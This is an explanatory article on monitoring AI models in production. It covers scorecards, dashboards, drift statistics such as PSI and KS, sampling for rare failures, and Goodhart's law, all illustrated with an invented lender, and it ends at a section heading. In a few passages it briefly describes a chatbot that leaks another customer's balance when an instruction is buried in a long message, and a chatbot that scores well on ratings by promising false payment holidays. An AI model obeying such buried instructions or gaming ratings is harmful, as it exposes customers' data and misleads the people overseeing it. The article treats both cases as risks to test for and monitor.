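# Model Scorecards and Usage Dashboards for Responding to Drift, Unexpected Outputs and Vulnerabilities

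## What scorecards and dashboards show, and to whom

A model scorecard is a periodic summary that grades an AI model against set targets, such as a minimum accuracy or a maximum difference in error rates between men and women. A usage dashboard continuously displays how many requests a model receives, who sends them, what they cost, how long the answers take, how many requests fail and how users rate the answers. Organisations that run AI models use both to notice when a model no longer does its job and to decide whether someone should step in. A "model" here is a program whose behaviour comes from data rather than hand-written rules, such as one that estimates whether a bank's borrower will repay, or the language model behind a customer-service chatbot.

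Machine learning systems can stay online and return technically valid responses while their accuracy, fairness or safety gets worse. *Monitoring Machine Learning Systems in Production* (Naveed, Pasquini and colleagues, 2026) calls these silent failures. For example, a credit model that has gone wrong still returns a percentage for every applicant. Traditional software monitoring, which checks whether servers respond and how fast, does not detect these failures.

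A model card, often mentioned alongside scorecards and dashboards, is a document that a developer issues with a model to describe its purpose, tests and limits at that date. People deciding whether to adopt a model read its card, normally once for each version. Scorecards and dashboards come later, and their main reader is the operator, the person or team responsible for the model in use, whether or not they built it.

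A scorecard typically comes out monthly or quarterly, and many of its readers are not technical. Microsoft's *Share Responsible AI insights using the Responsible AI scorecard (preview)* lists product managers, business leaders, auditors and risk officers alongside data scientists, and the scorecard is meant to help them decide whether to deploy a model or improve it further. Engineers on duty check the usage dashboard daily or when they get an alert, and decide whether anything needs investigating. But the ride-hailing company Uber sets a separate update frequency for each measure on its scorecards, according to its *Model Excellence Scores*, so a scorecard there can be nearly as current as a dashboard.

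### Where the formats come from

In lending, "scorecard" has an older meaning that still causes confusion. A credit scorecard grades applicants, whereas a model scorecard grades the model itself. In a 1997 bulletin warning banks about the misuse of credit scoring models, the Office of the Comptroller of the Currency, which regulates US national banks, noted that these models, "also called score cards", were already more than 50 years old. Each bank picks a cut-off score to suit its appetite for risk, as FDIC's *Risk Management Examination Manual for Credit Card Activities* (2007) describes.

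Lenders were also early to face the central difficulty of monitoring. They learn whether a score was right only after the borrower has repaid or failed to. In workshop slides, OCC (2006) warned that lenders "Cannot wait for backtesting results", where backtesting means comparing old predictions with what later happened. It recommended watching the distribution of scores instead, to see whether the applicant population had stayed stable, and then running a "characteristic analysis" to explain any deviation. Machine-learning teams would now call this drift monitoring.

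*The ML Test Score* (Breck, Cai and colleagues, 2017), a paper from Google, proposes a rubric for grading how carefully a team looks after its model. It has 28 tests, seven each for data, model development, infrastructure and monitoring. A team earns half a point for running a test by hand and documenting the result, and a full point if a system runs the test automatically and repeatedly. The final score is the lowest of the four group totals. A team with totals of 6, 5 and 4 in three groups and 1 in monitoring scores 1, a level the paper associates with possible "serious holes in reliability". Anything above 5 counts as exceptional.

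When Breck and colleagues interviewed 36 Google teams, they found that no test had been implemented by more than 80% of them. One of the least common tests, which they thought perhaps the most important, checks that the model receives the same values in live use as it would have received in training. The interviews also revealed gaps that the teams had not noticed. One team realised only when asked that it could not tell whether its global service was giving poor predictions in a single country. This suggests that the rubric is useful as a checklist. The paper does not establish whether systems with higher scores fail less often, because its only check on the scale was that it agreed with people's general impressions of the systems. *Maturity Framework for Enhancing Machine Learning Quality* (2025) sets out a more recent scheme of the same kind, which draws on experience at the travel company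 Booking.com.

*Model Cards for Model Reporting* (Mitchell, Wu and colleagues, 2018), presented at a conference in January 2019, proposed the model card, a record of one or two pages in nine sections: model details, intended use, factors that may affect performance, metrics, evaluation data, training data, quantitative analyses, ethical considerations, and caveats and recommendations. Mitchell and colleagues objected that developers released models with almost no account of where they worked badly. For instance, commercial face-recognition systems failed to detect the face of the researcher Joy Buolamwini, and the pattern of errors behind that failure came to light only after the systems were in use. Mitchell and colleagues therefore asked for results broken down by group and by combinations of groups, such as age and sex together. They expected readers to range from developers choosing between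 models to people affected by a model's decisions, who might use the card to seek a remedy.

Model cards have spread widely. *What's documented in AI?* (2024) analysed about 32,000 of them and found that they had a moderate effect on how often people downloaded the models. Hugging Face, a website for sharing models, offers a tool for writing them, and *Model Cards Explained*, by the data company Snowflake, notes that OpenAI and Google DeepMind publish such documents with their major releases. Downloads measure whether a card helps people choose a model, but not whether it helps anyone run one. Mitchell and colleagues hoped that practitioners would use cards to track performance over time, which is hard to do with a document that has a fixed date.

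Microsoft's Responsible AI scorecard is closer to the definition at the start of this section. Minsoo (2022), in *Responsible AI Dashboard and Scorecard in Azure Machine Learning*, introduced it as a report for people who would not use the company's interactive analysis tool. Microsoft calls that tool the Responsible AI dashboard, but specialists use it to analyze a model on a chosen set of test data, not to track usage. The scorecard is a PDF that compares the model's performance with targets the operator set beforehand. In Minsoo's sample, the target for a model that scores programmers from 0 to 10 is an average error of at most 2 points. The scorecard also covers the data, the groups on which the model does best and worst, the inputs that most influence its predictions, fairness, and estimates of cause and effect. In Minsoo's deliberately silly example, the breakdown by group shows that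 the errors cluster among programmers who live in Antarctica.

More than three years later, the feature was still in public preview. In a copy from December 2025, Microsoft's *Use Responsible AI scorecard (preview) in Azure Machine Learning* advises against using the scorecard for production workloads (live services). A Microsoft documentation page online in March 2026 still lists it among the supported tools.

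Uber's scheme, published in March 2024, borrows its terms from the engineers who keep websites running. An *indicator* is a measured quantity, an *objective* is the range it should fall in, and an *agreement* combines all the indicators for one use of a model into an overall pass or fail. The published indicators cover data quality, the freshness of the training data, drift, whether the model's predictions come with explanations, and accuracy on live traffic. Each agreement has an owner, and a designated team receives the alerts. Uber credits the scheme with a 60% improvement in its models' overall prediction performance, but does not say how it measured this or compare it with what would have happened without the scheme, so the figure is best read as the company's claim about its own work.

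Uber was still using the scores in 2025. Its *Raising the Bar on ML Model Deployment Safety* describes a second score, now used with them, that tracks whether safeguards are in place. This score covers the share of models that a team has evaluated in the last 30 days, the share of new versions that have run silently alongside the old one on live requests, the coverage of code tests, and the share of models with working monitoring and alerts. Like the ML Test Score, it grades the care taken.

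### Drift, unexpected outputs and vulnerabilities

A hypothetical lender has two models. One estimates the probability that an applicant for a personal loan will default, which the lender defines as falling 90 days behind on payments within twelve months. The other is a chatbot that answers customers' questions about their accounts. The lender operates the chatbot, but the underlying language model comes from an outside company. Four things can go wrong with these models.

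Input drift is a change in the data a model receives, compared with a reference period. For example, a lender might start to advertise on a price-comparison website and receive more applications from young people with short credit histories. The model's predictions for each of them may still be correct.

Concept drift is a change in the relation between the inputs and the correct answer. For example, when interest rates rise, borrowers with large mortgages begin to miss payments they would have met a year earlier. Their application forms look the same as before, so the model's estimates of their risk are too low.

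An unexpected output is one the operator did not intend or test for, and it can occur without drift. For example, the chatbot tells a customer that he may skip a month's payment free of charge, which the lender does not allow. Other customers asked the same question that week and got the right answer.

A vulnerability is a weakness that someone could exploit. For example, a chatbot might disclose another customer's balance when a long message has a certain instruction buried in it. If nobody has sent such a message yet, records of live traffic won't show the weakness.

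Some displays combine different kinds of drift. Uber's drift indicator reports changes in the inputs, the outcomes and the relation between them as a single number from 0 to 1. The actions Uber lists beside it range from retraining the model on fresh data to checking whether the systems that supply the model's data still work. Someone who sees the number rise still has to find out what changed.

### Why changed predictions are only a proxy

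The model's own output is the easiest thing to watch. If the lender's model predicted an average default rate of 4.2% last month and predicts 5.1% today, any dashboard can plot the change within minutes. The change's implications for accuracy are much less clear.

Here *x* is the data on an application, *f*(*x*) is the model's predicted probability of default, and *y* is the outcome, which is 1 for a default and 0 otherwise. Input drift changes how often each *x* occurs, and concept drift changes how often *y* = 1 for a given *x*. The average prediction depends only on *f* and the mix of applications, not on the outcomes.

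Suppose there are only two kinds of applicant. The model correctly predicts 3% for those with long credit histories and 8% for those with short ones. If 24% of applicants have short histories, the average prediction is 0.76 × 3% + 0.24 × 8% = 4.2%. If the comparison website raises that share to 42%, the average becomes 0.58 × 3% + 0.42 × 8% = 5.1%. The average has risen by about a fifth, although the model is as accurate as before.

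Suppose instead that the mix stays the same but conditions worsen, so that 13% of the short-history group will default. The true rate is now 0.76 × 3% + 0.24 × 13% = 5.4%. The average prediction on the dashboard stays flat at 4.2%, while the lender takes on more bad debt than it planned for. A change in predictions is therefore a reason to investigate, but it is neither necessary nor sufficient for a loss of accuracy.

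To measure accuracy itself, the lender needs labels, which are the true outcomes against which it checks predictions. Label delay is the time between a prediction and the arrival of its label, and it depends on the task. Breck and colleagues note that a company predicting whether a user will click on an advertisement gets the label almost immediately. A lender must wait up to a year. It can learn that a borrower is a bad risk after a few months, but it can confirm a good one only after the full twelve. It never gets labels for the applicants it turned down.

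Breck and colleagues suggest two ways to manage in the meantime. The first is to check for statistical bias by testing whether predictions match outcomes on average. For example, of the cases to which a model assigns a probability of 0.9, nine in ten should turn out positive. They add that an unbiased model is not necessarily a good one. A model that gave every applicant a 4.2% probability of default could pass this check overall but would be useless for choosing between them. The second is to have people label a sample of recent requests by hand. This works for the chatbot, because a member of staff can compare its answers with the lender's policy. It does little for the loan model, because nobody can tell from an application form whether the applicant will default.

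### The lender's two displays

The invented lender's scorecard for April to June 2026 goes to its risk committee in July. AUC, in the top row, is the chance that the model rates a randomly chosen defaulter as riskier than a randomly chosen borrower who repaid; an AUC of 0.5 is no better than a coin toss. The Population Stability Index (PSI) measures how far a distribution has moved from its baseline, the reference data or period with which the lender compares current readings.

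**Invented scorecard, second quarter of 2026**

| System | Measure | Cases | Target | Reading | Grade |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Loan model | AUC | 18,000 loans made April–June 2025 | at least 0.75 | 0.77 | Pass |
| Loan model | Actual ÷ predicted defaults | Same loans | 0.90 to 1.10 | 684 ÷ 648 = 1.06 | Pass |
| Loan model | Actual ÷ predicted defaults, borrowers under 25 | 1,500 of the same loans | 0.90 to 1.10 | 96 ÷ 78 = 1.23 | Fail |
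| Loan model | PSI of predictions, against 2024 | 30,000 applications, April–June 2026 | below 0.10 | 0.14 | Fail |
| Loan model | Gap in approval rate, men and women | Same applications | at most 5 points | 3 points | Pass |
| Chatbot | Answers that agree with policy | 400 answers read by staff | at least 97% | 390 (97.5%) | Pass |
| Chatbot | Attack messages that extract account data | Fixed set of 200 | 0 | 3 | Fail |

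The "cases" column shows which people each grade describes. Because of label delay, the newest loans with complete outcomes are a year old, so the first three grades describe last year's borrowers. The PSI describes this year's applicants, who differ from last year's borrowers and for whom no complete outcomes exist yet. A committee member therefore cannot conclude from "AUC: pass" that the model is accurate today.

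The row for borrowers under 25 is a slice, a subset of cases that the lender measures separately. Actual defaults exceeded predictions by 6% across all loans, but by 23% among these borrowers. Breck and colleagues give a more extreme example, in which accuracy rises by 1% worldwide but falls by 50% in one country. Their rule of taking the lowest group score reflects the same concern about averages. Four of the lender's seven rows are passes, so an average would hide the fact that the chatbot gives away account data.

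The usage dashboard covers the same two systems. The readings below are for the 24 hours to 14:00 on Tuesday 14 July 2026.

**Invented usage dashboard**

| | Loan model, last 24 hours | Loan model, 28-day daily average | Chatbot, last 24 hours | Chatbot, 28-day daily average |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Requests | 412 | 335 | 6,150 | 5,900 |
| Different users | 405 | 329 | 2,050 | 1,970 |
| Cost | $8 | $7 | $185 | $177 |
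| 95% of answers arrive within | 0.3 s | 0.3 s | 4.1 s | 3.9 s |
| Failed requests | 0.2% | 0.2% | 0.6% | 0.5% |
| Average predicted default rate | 5.1% | 4.2% | n/a | n/a |
| Rated answers marked unhelpful | n/a | n/a | 7% | 8% |

The loan model has handled more requests than usual today, and its applicants look riskier. The chatbot's figures are all close to normal, and its user ratings have improved slightly, even though it failed its security test. No customer has sent any of the three attack messages that succeeded, so the weakness has not affected requests, costs or ratings. The false promise of a free payment holiday would not stand out in these figures either, because a customer who receives it has good reason to mark the answer as helpful.

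### From a reading to a response

Going from setting up such a display to acting on it takes six stages, which follow the division of work in Naveed and colleagues' literature review: define, observe, detect, notify, analyse and respond. The lender's rise in predicted defaults can illustrate them.

To *define* is to decide what to measure, what to compare it with and who is responsible. The lender chose the average predicted default rate and used the previous 28 days as the baseline. It set the threshold, the value at which a reading triggers an alert or an action, at 0.8 percentage points in either direction. It also named an engineer to receive the alert, a step that is easy to neglect. Several of the Google teams that Breck and colleagues met assumed that the larger service that supplied their data, or the one that passed on their predictions, would detect any problem. Uber, by contrast,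 notifies the owners of connected models as well.

*Observing* means recording the requests, the predictions and, once they are available, the labels. *Detecting* means comparing that record with the baseline. Here, 5.1% is 0.9 points above the baseline of 4.2%, which crosses the threshold. The lender's software does both automatically.

Scorecards and dashboards belong to the *notify* stage, when the result reaches a person. An engineer receives an alert on her phone or opens a dashboard when she chooses, while a committee reviews a scorecard at its next meeting. Someone still has to interpret the figures. Some systems skip this stage. When Uber gives a new version of a model a small share of live traffic, software automatically restores the previous version if errors, delays or processor load exceed their limits. Those limits suit automation because a surge in failed requests is bad whatever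 the cause, whereas whether a higher predicted default rate is bad depends on its cause.

To *analyse* is to find the cause. The engineer sees that more applicants than usual appear to have short credit histories. The comparison website may have brought in new customers, or one of the lender's credit bureaus may have switched from reporting the length of a credit history in months to reporting it in years, so that 60 becomes 5 and an established borrower looks like a new one. Breck and colleagues warn that such changes can alter the meaning of an input without producing values odd enough to trigger other checks. Both explanations fit the dashboard equally well, so she has to open individual applications, or split the figures by bureau and by advertising channel, to tell them apart.

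The lender needs to know the cause before it can respond sensibly. If the website explains the rise, the model is working as intended, and the lender must decide whether it wants these customers at these prices. If the bureau changed its units, the lender must correct the feed and score the affected applicants again. Retraining on the new data, a natural reaction to a drift alert, would make matters worse because the model would learn from the wrong numbers.

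## The statistics of drift and rare failures

The lender's loan model failed one row of its scorecard because its Population Stability Index (PSI) was 0.14 and the target was below 0.10. What that number means depends on how the lender calculated it, how many applications the calculation included, and whether a shift in the applications affects the model's accuracy.

### How the Population Stability Index works

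To calculate a PSI, an analyst sorts the baseline data into bins and then works out what share of the current data falls into each bin. Minitab's *Details about the Population Stability Index (PSI)*, a help page for a statistics program, describes the usual method, with ten bins that each hold about a tenth of the baseline. If *q* is a bin's share of the baseline and *p* is its share of the current data, then

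PSI = the sum over all bins of (*p* − *q*) × ln(*p* ÷ *q*),

where ln is the natural logarithm. Suppose the lender sorts its 2024 applicants into four equal bins by the length of their credit history and then looks at this quarter's applicants.

| Credit history | Baseline | Current | Difference | ln(current ÷ baseline) | Contribution |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Shortest | 25% | 40% | +0.15 | 0.470 | 0.071 |
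| Fairly short | 25% | 25% | 0 | 0 | 0 |
| Fairly long | 25% | 20% | −0.05 | −0.223 | 0.011 |
| Longest | 25% | 15% | −0.10 | −0.511 | 0.051 |
| **PSI** | | | | | **0.133** |

The difference and the logarithm always have the same sign, so no contribution is negative and a rise in one bin can't cancel a fall in another. But the total doesn't show the direction of the shift. If the shares had been 15%, 20%, 25% and 40%, because the lender had attracted people with long histories, the PSI would be the same.

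*An Information-Theoretic Framework for Credit Risk Modeling* (Sudjianto and Burakov, 2025) points out that the formula is identical to the Jeffreys divergence, a measure from information theory. Its value has no upper limit, and small bins can add a lot to it. A bin that grows from 0.1% of applicants to 2% adds 0.057, nearly as much as the 15-point rise in short histories above.

If nobody in the current data falls into a bin, the logarithm for that bin is infinite and so is the PSI, as du Pisanie, Budde and colleagues (2023) note in *A critical review of existing and new population stability testing procedures*. Potgieter, Van Zyl and colleagues (2023), in *The Population Resemblance Statistic*, write the formula to skip such bins, so a group of customers that vanishes altogether adds nothing to the total. The same data can therefore produce an infinite PSI in one program and a modest one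 in another.

The customary PSI thresholds assume proportions, and using percentages instead inflates the result a hundredfold. *Assessing the representativeness of large medical data using population stability index* (Lu, Song and colleagues, 2025) compared the ages of US cancer patients in 2000 and 2016 and reported a PSI of 2.96, more than ten times the threshold for a significant change. The published working subtracts percentages, such as 10.47 from 13.61, rather than proportions, such as 0.1047 from 0.1361. Calculated from proportions, the PSI is 0.03, which counts as no change. The reported 2.96 was the highest score in the study, so if the other scores were calculated the same way, none of them would reach even the lower threshold once corrected.

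### Thresholds and sample size

Potgieter and colleagues trace the usual PSI thresholds to a 1994 book on credit scoring by E. M. Lewis. In Lewis's example, the lender does nothing if the PSI is below 0.10, investigates if it is between 0.10 and 0.25, and may have to rebuild the model if it is above 0.25. Lewis did not derive these numbers from an error rate or an amount of lost accuracy.

Other authors use different cut-offs. *Metric Hub* (2026), a library of data-quality measures for medical AI, sets the upper threshold at 0.2, as does Minitab. Sudjianto and Burakov use 0.02 and 0.10, and say that anything above 0.10 requires recalibration. The worked example's PSI of 0.13 is therefore a minor change by one standard but requires recalibration by another. Some designs tie an action directly to the PSI. *SmartMLOps Studio* (Jin, Su and Zhu, 2025) flags a model for retraining when its PSI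 passes a threshold, typically 0.25, without allowing for sample size.

Sample size matters because two samples from the same population rarely match exactly, and every mismatch adds to the PSI. Chen, Jain and colleagues (2024), in *Enhancing Reliability in Recommendation Systems*, a paper from the job site Indeed, quote a result by the statisticians Yurdakul and Naranjo. If nothing has drifted, the expected PSI is roughly

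(1/*n* + 1/*m*) × (*B* − 1),

where *n* and *m* are the sizes of the two samples and *B* is the number of bins. With two samples of 100 and ten bins, this is 0.02 × 9 = 0.18. The operator should therefore expect a reading in Lewis's "investigate" range when nothing has changed. The standard deviation is (1/*n* + 1/*m*) × √(2(*B* − 1)), or 0.085 here, so chance alone will push about one reading in twenty above 0.18 + 1.645 × 0.085 = 0.32.

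The lender's loan model handled 412 applications in the last 24 hours. If a twelfth of the applicants were under 25, as in last year's loans, that is about 34 people. Comparing them in ten bins with the same age group over the previous 28 days gives an expected PSI of about 0.28 even without drift. A dashboard that applied the 0.25 threshold to this group every day would raise an alert on most days.

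Potgieter and colleagues simulated the problem by drawing a million samples at each of several sample sizes. They compared each sample with a fixed baseline of equal bins, once with no change in the population and once with a moderate change (a true PSI of 0.1). These are their results for ten bins.

| Sample size | Chance of a PSI of 0.25 or more, no change | Same, moderate change |
|---|---|---|
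| 50 | 24% | 55% |
| 100 | 0.9% | 25% |
| 200 | below 0.01% | 4% |
| 500 | below 0.01% | 0.03% |

The right-hand column describes a single change in the population. A bank with 50 borrowers would more often than not conclude that it had to rebuild its model, while a bank with 500 almost never would. The larger bank is arguably right, since Lewis's scheme requires only an investigation at 0.1, but the two banks should not reach opposite conclusions about the same shift. Minitab's advice makes the problem worse by suggesting that larger thresholds may suit processes with hundreds of observations, because the PSI tends to increase with sample size. When nothing has drifted, the PSI tends to decrease as the sample grows.

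Du Pisanie and colleagues describe a simple way to set a threshold that accounts for sample size. The analyst treats the baseline shares as the true ones, simulates a sample as large as the current one, and calculates its PSI. After many thousands of repetitions, the threshold is the value that only 5% of the simulated samples exceed. The method works for any number of bins and needs no formula for the threshold. Sudjianto and Burakov propose a shortcut that divides the PSI by an estimated standard error and treats the result as normally distributed around zero. This assumption cannot hold when nothing has changed, because the PSI is never negative.

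Such a threshold only rules out chance, and with large samples even very small shifts can exceed it. If the lender's 2024 baseline holds 120,000 applications, chance would take the quarterly PSI above 0.0007 only one time in twenty. The reading of 0.14 certainly reflects a real shift, but so would a reading of 0.001, which is too small to need a risk committee's attention.

Potgieter and colleagues try to solve both problems. Their replacement for the PSI adds up (*p* − *q*)² ÷ *q* over the bins, and its thresholds depend on the sample size and on how large a shift in any bin the bank will tolerate. They tested it on portfolios from a South African financial company. In one, 50 borrowers should have divided evenly into five groups of 10, but the groups had 2, 9, 12, 13 and 14. The PSI was 0.31, high enough for a rebuild on Lewis's scale, but the new measure was only high enough for closer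 monitoring. In another, 10,000 borrowers should have formed 20 groups of 500, and the groups ranged from 390 to 600. The new measure was above its threshold for a rebuild, although the PSI was a negligible 0.015.

The second verdict is not clearly an improvement. The recommended tolerance shrinks as the sample grows, to about 15 borrowers per group of 500 in the large portfolio, so it mostly reflects sampling error and is a poor guide to how much change would harm the bank. There were also no default records to show which verdict was correct. An operator would do better to base the tolerance on consequences, for instance by working out how large a shift would materially change expected losses.

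### Drift tests

The Kolmogorov–Smirnov (KS) test does not require bins. For every possible value of an input, the analyst calculates the shares of the baseline and the current data that lie at or below it, then finds the largest gap between the two shares. For two samples of individual values drawn from the same distribution, the gap exceeds 1.36 × √(1/*n* + 1/*m*) about 5% of the time, where *n* and *m* are the sample sizes.

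In the credit-history example, the running totals at the bin edges are 25%, 50%, 75% and 100% for the baseline and 40%, 65%, 85% and 100% for the current data. The largest gap is 0.15, though it could be slightly larger in the individual histories because the widest gap may fall inside a bin. A gap of 0.15 is not significant with 100 applicants in each sample, where the limit is 0.19, but it is well above the limit of 0.06 that applies with 1,000 in each.

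PSI and the KS test can disagree. Chen and colleagues show a pair of score distributions with a PSI of 0.284, above the rebuild threshold, but a KS test p-value of 0.173, meaning that chance would produce a gap that large about 17% of the time. Many of the differences were between neighbouring bins, and these add up in the PSI but largely cancel in the KS test's running totals. The KS test also needs values with a natural order, so it suits incomes but not application channels such as branch, website and phone.

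It also has the large-sample problem. Du Pisanie and colleagues imagine a bank whose customers were 50% male when it built its model and are 50.5% male now. With 100,000 customers, the KS test gives a p-value of 0.15%, so the bank would have to declare the population unstable over half a percentage point. They suggest reporting the size of the change alongside the test, using the overlap, which is the sum of the smaller of the two shares in each bin. For the credit-history example, the overlap is 25 + 25 + 20 + 15 = 85%, which a committee can understand without knowing what a p-value is.

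Both methods compare two batches of data. A sequential detector instead updates a running total with each new reading, which helps it catch changes too small to stand out on any single day. One of the simplest is the CUSUM (cumulative sum) method, based on work E. S. Page published in 1954. The operator chooses a normal level, an allowance for ordinary variation and an alarm limit. Each day the software subtracts the normal level and the allowance from the reading and adds the result to the total, resetting the total to zero if it would fall below that. The alarm goes off when the total passes the limit.

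For example, the lender's average predicted default rate might have a normal level of 4.2%, an allowance of 0.2 points and a limit of 1 point. If the next six daily readings are 4.5%, 4.7%, 4.4%, 4.8%, 4.6% and 4.7%, the total goes from 0.1 to 0.4, stays at 0.4, then climbs to 0.8, 1.0 and 1.3, and the alarm goes off on the sixth day. The lender's existing rule, which looks for a single reading 0.8 points from the average, would not have raised an alarm on any of those days. A lower limit would catch the change sooner but cause more false alarms. The software also keeps a second total in the other direction to catch falls.

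*Retrain, Alert, or Rollback?* (Sadeghian, Shafaei et al., 2026) lists several methods related to this one, including ADWIN, which keeps a window of recent readings and drops the older part once it differs significantly from the newer part. Any of them can track inputs or errors, but tracking errors requires labels, so it always lags by the label delay.

### What inputs alone cannot reveal

It would be convenient if a better statistic could remove the need for labels. It cannot, and the reason is short enough to give in full. The probability of an application *x* with outcome *y* is

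P(*x*, *y*) = P(*x*) × P(*y* given *x*).

Input drift changes P(*x*), and concept drift changes P(*y* | *x*). Suppose two lenders use the same model and have the same mix of applicants, so P(*x*) is identical, but more of the second lender's borrowers default. Any statistic that uses only the applications and the model's predictions has the same distribution at both lenders. If it triggers an alert on 5% of days at the first, it will also do so on 5% of days at the second. No such statistic can detect the difference in defaults, however much data it uses.

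Concept drift often comes with some change in the inputs, so an input alert can be a useful early sign. But the size of the alert is a poor guide to how much the model's performance has fallen. Williams, Sinha and colleagues (2026), in *Simulation of covariate and concept drift in machine learning hospital admission prediction*, trained a model to predict which emergency patients one Australian hospital would admit. They trained it on patients from 2016 and 2017 and ran it on the records for 2018 to 2023. The PSI for the patient's main complaint, one of the model's most important inputs, exceeded 0.25 in all but one quarter. Yet the model's AUC, which measures its ability to rank patients by risk, averaged 0.875 over those six years, compared with 0.860 in the training period.

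The alert was correct, however. The average gap between predicted and actual admission rates rose from 1.2 to 4.7 percentage points, and the error in the daily forecast of beds needed rose from almost nothing to 7.4 beds. The model still put patients in roughly the right order, so anyone using it only to rank them could have ignored the drift. But its probabilities had become unreliable, which was a problem for anyone using them to plan beds.

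An operator can estimate accuracy without new labels by making an assumption about what has changed, for example that only the mix of inputs has. Suppose the lender's chatbot used to answer 98% of questions about balances correctly and 90% of questions about mortgages, and that mortgage questions have grown from 20% to 40% of the total. Estimated accuracy is now 0.6 × 98% + 0.4 × 90% = 94.8%, down from 96.4%. With many inputs, the analyst applies the same idea to each old labelled case, giving more weight to cases that have become more common. The method requires old examples of every kind of input that now arrives. It also fails if the lender changed its mortgage policy last week and the chatbot still gives out the old one.

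Alternatively, the operator can estimate accuracy by assuming that the model's probabilities are still correct. If a model assigns a probability of 90% to 800 predictions and 60% to another 200, about 720 + 120 = 840 of the 1,000 should be right. This assumption can fail, as it did for the hospital model, whose probabilities had deteriorated.

Another option is to assume that only the frequency of each outcome has changed, and that cases with a given outcome look the same as before. Suppose a fraud filter flags 80% of fraudulent applications and 5% of honest ones. If it now flags 12.5% of all applications, then under this assumption the share of fraud is (12.5 − 5) ÷ (80 − 5) = 10%, and the filter's accuracy is 0.1 × 80% + 0.9 × 95% = 93.5%. If fraudsters have learned to write more convincing applications, the calculation underestimates the share of fraud and overestimates the filter's accuracy.

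Unlabelled data can sometimes show that these assumptions are wrong, but it cannot confirm them. Even a small sample of new labels is therefore worth collecting where people can supply them, as they can for the chatbot.

### False alarms, slices and rare failures

Suppose a bank tests 100 inputs for drift every day at the 5% level. If nothing has drifted, it should expect 100 × 0.05 = 5 false alarms a day. If the tests are independent, the chance of a day with no false alarms is 0.95 to the power of 100, or 0.6%. Real inputs tend to move together, so the average is still five a day but the alarms cluster. The bank may see few alarms for a week and then thirty in one day.

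The simplest correction is to divide the 5% by the number of tests. Each test then uses a level of 0.05%, and the bank has a false alarm on about one day in twenty. However, each test needs stronger evidence to raise an alarm, so it misses more real changes. Often a better approach is to test only the inputs that most affect the model's predictions and show the rest on a dashboard that engineers can check when something looks wrong. Running fewer tests also limits the alert fatigue that sets in when most alarms are false.

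However, testing fewer things conflicts with the need to look at slices. Suppose a model is 90% accurate on a slice with 5% of the traffic and 96% accurate on everything else. Its overall accuracy is 0.05 × 90% + 0.95 × 96% = 95.7%. If accuracy on the slice falls to 60%, the slice loses a third of its correct answers, but overall accuracy drops by only 1.5 percentage points, to 0.05 × 60% + 0.95 × 96% = 94.2%.

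The failure is much easier to notice if the operator counts errors in the slice separately, which requires no extra checks. If staff check 400 random cases, they should expect the total number of errors to rise from about 17 to 23, but chance alone would produce 23 or more about one time in ten. About 20 of those cases come from the slice, where the expected number of errors rises from 2 to 8. Chance alone would produce 8 or more errors there less than once in 2,000 times.

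This only works for slices someone has thought to define, and defining more of them soon leaves too few cases in each. Six age groups, two sexes, four application channels and ten regions make 480 combinations, and the loan model receives 412 applications a day. On a given day, most combinations would have one case or none, and testing them all would bring back the false alarms. A reasonable compromise is to choose a handful of slices in advance, because the law protects a group or because a mistake there would be serious, and to search the other combinations occasionally using data pooled over months. Because the worst of 480 slices will look bad by chance alone, any problem found in such a search needs checking on fresh data.

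Rare failures are harder still. If a chatbot gives a dangerous answer once in 10,000 outputs, the chance that at least one appears among 1,000 randomly chosen outputs is

1 − (1 − 1/10,000)^1,000 = 9.5%.

If the lender's chatbot fails in one of every 10,000 answers, reviewers checking the 400 answers on its scorecard have a 4% chance of seeing the failure. At about 6,000 requests a day, the chatbot would give around 18 such answers a month.

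If reviewers find no failures in *n* random outputs, they can be 95% confident that the true failure rate is below about 3/*n*. For 1,000 outputs, that upper limit is 0.3%, or 30 failures in 10,000. To have a 95% chance of seeing a failure that occurs once in 10,000 outputs, they would have to read about 30,000.

Targeted sampling can greatly reduce the number of answers reviewers need to read. Suppose a simple filter selects 2% of the chatbot's answers, such as those that mention fees or waivers, and these include 70% of the dangerous ones. The failure rate among the selected answers is then 0.35% instead of 0.01%, and reviewers who read 1,000 of them have a 97% chance of finding at least one dangerous answer. If a language model does the selecting, its errors affect which answers the reviewers see.

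However, a filter is likely to miss kinds of failure its designer didn't anticipate, so reviewers should also read some randomly chosen answers. They should record how likely each answer was to be selected and use this to correct their estimate of the overall failure rate. Without that correction, the estimate for the chatbot in this example would be 35 times the true rate.

Random sampling does little to find vulnerabilities, because ordinary traffic may never trigger them. The lender's fixed set of 200 attack messages gives better evidence about them than any number of ordinary conversations, although it covers only the attacks its writers knew about.

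### Composite grades and Goodhart's law

Combining these figures into a single grade, as a committee may be tempted to do, can hide a serious weakness. Suppose a scorecard gives marks out of 100 on five measures. One model scores 80 on all five, and another scores 95 on four but 20 on security. Both average 80, but the second model should probably not be online because of its security score, while the first could use some general improvement.

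Averaging lets a strength in one area make up for a weakness in another, and the weights determine by how much. Doubling the weight on security in this example would lower the second model's grade to 70 and leave the first at 80, so whoever sets the weights largely decides the ranking. Averages also hide changes in opposite directions. Du Pisanie and colleagues describe a loan portfolio in which one input shifts towards riskier customers and another towards safer ones. The average predicted default rate stays the same, so an analyst who looks only at that would conclude nothing has changed. The hospital model would have posed a similar problem for a composite grade, since its ranking held up while its calibration got worse.

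Using the lowest mark as the overall grade, as Breck and colleagues do in their ML Test Score, prevents a good result from hiding a bad one. But when the marks are noisy, the lowest one tends to fall below its true value. If ten measures all have a true value of 90 and random errors with a standard deviation of 3, the lowest mark will average about 85. Adding more such measures would lower the grade further even if the model hadn't changed. A workable alternative is to set a minimum for each measure that matters on its own, such as security, and to show the separate marks beside any overall grade.

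Goodhart's law holds that a measure tends to stop tracking what it stood for once people use it as a target. For example, the PSI of 0.13 in the credit-history example would fail the lender's target of below 0.10. If the team merges the four bins into two, the baseline becomes 50/50 and the current split becomes 65/35. The PSI is then 0.15 × ln(1.3) − 0.15 × ln(0.7) = 0.093, which passes even though the applicants are the same. Replacing the 2024 baseline with last month's data would have a similar effect, because slow drift is usually small over a single month.

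Scores can become misleading without anyone cheating. Suppose a team tests 20 versions of a model on the same 400 cases, and all 20 have a true accuracy of 90%. Random variation will typically give the best of them a score of nearly 93%, and a team that picks that version will report an improvement of nearly 3 points that does not exist. Similarly, if the lender rewards its chatbot team for reducing the share of answers that customers mark as unhelpful, a chatbot that promises everyone a free payment holiday would score very well.

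The usual defences are to set the bins, baselines and slices before the results come in, and to test the chosen version again on cases not used to choose it. For the chatbot, the lender can compare the ratings with a random sample of answers that staff outside the team have checked against policy. If the ratings improve while the checked answers get worse, the ratings no longer measure quality.

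## When an alert should lead to escalation, retraining or rollback

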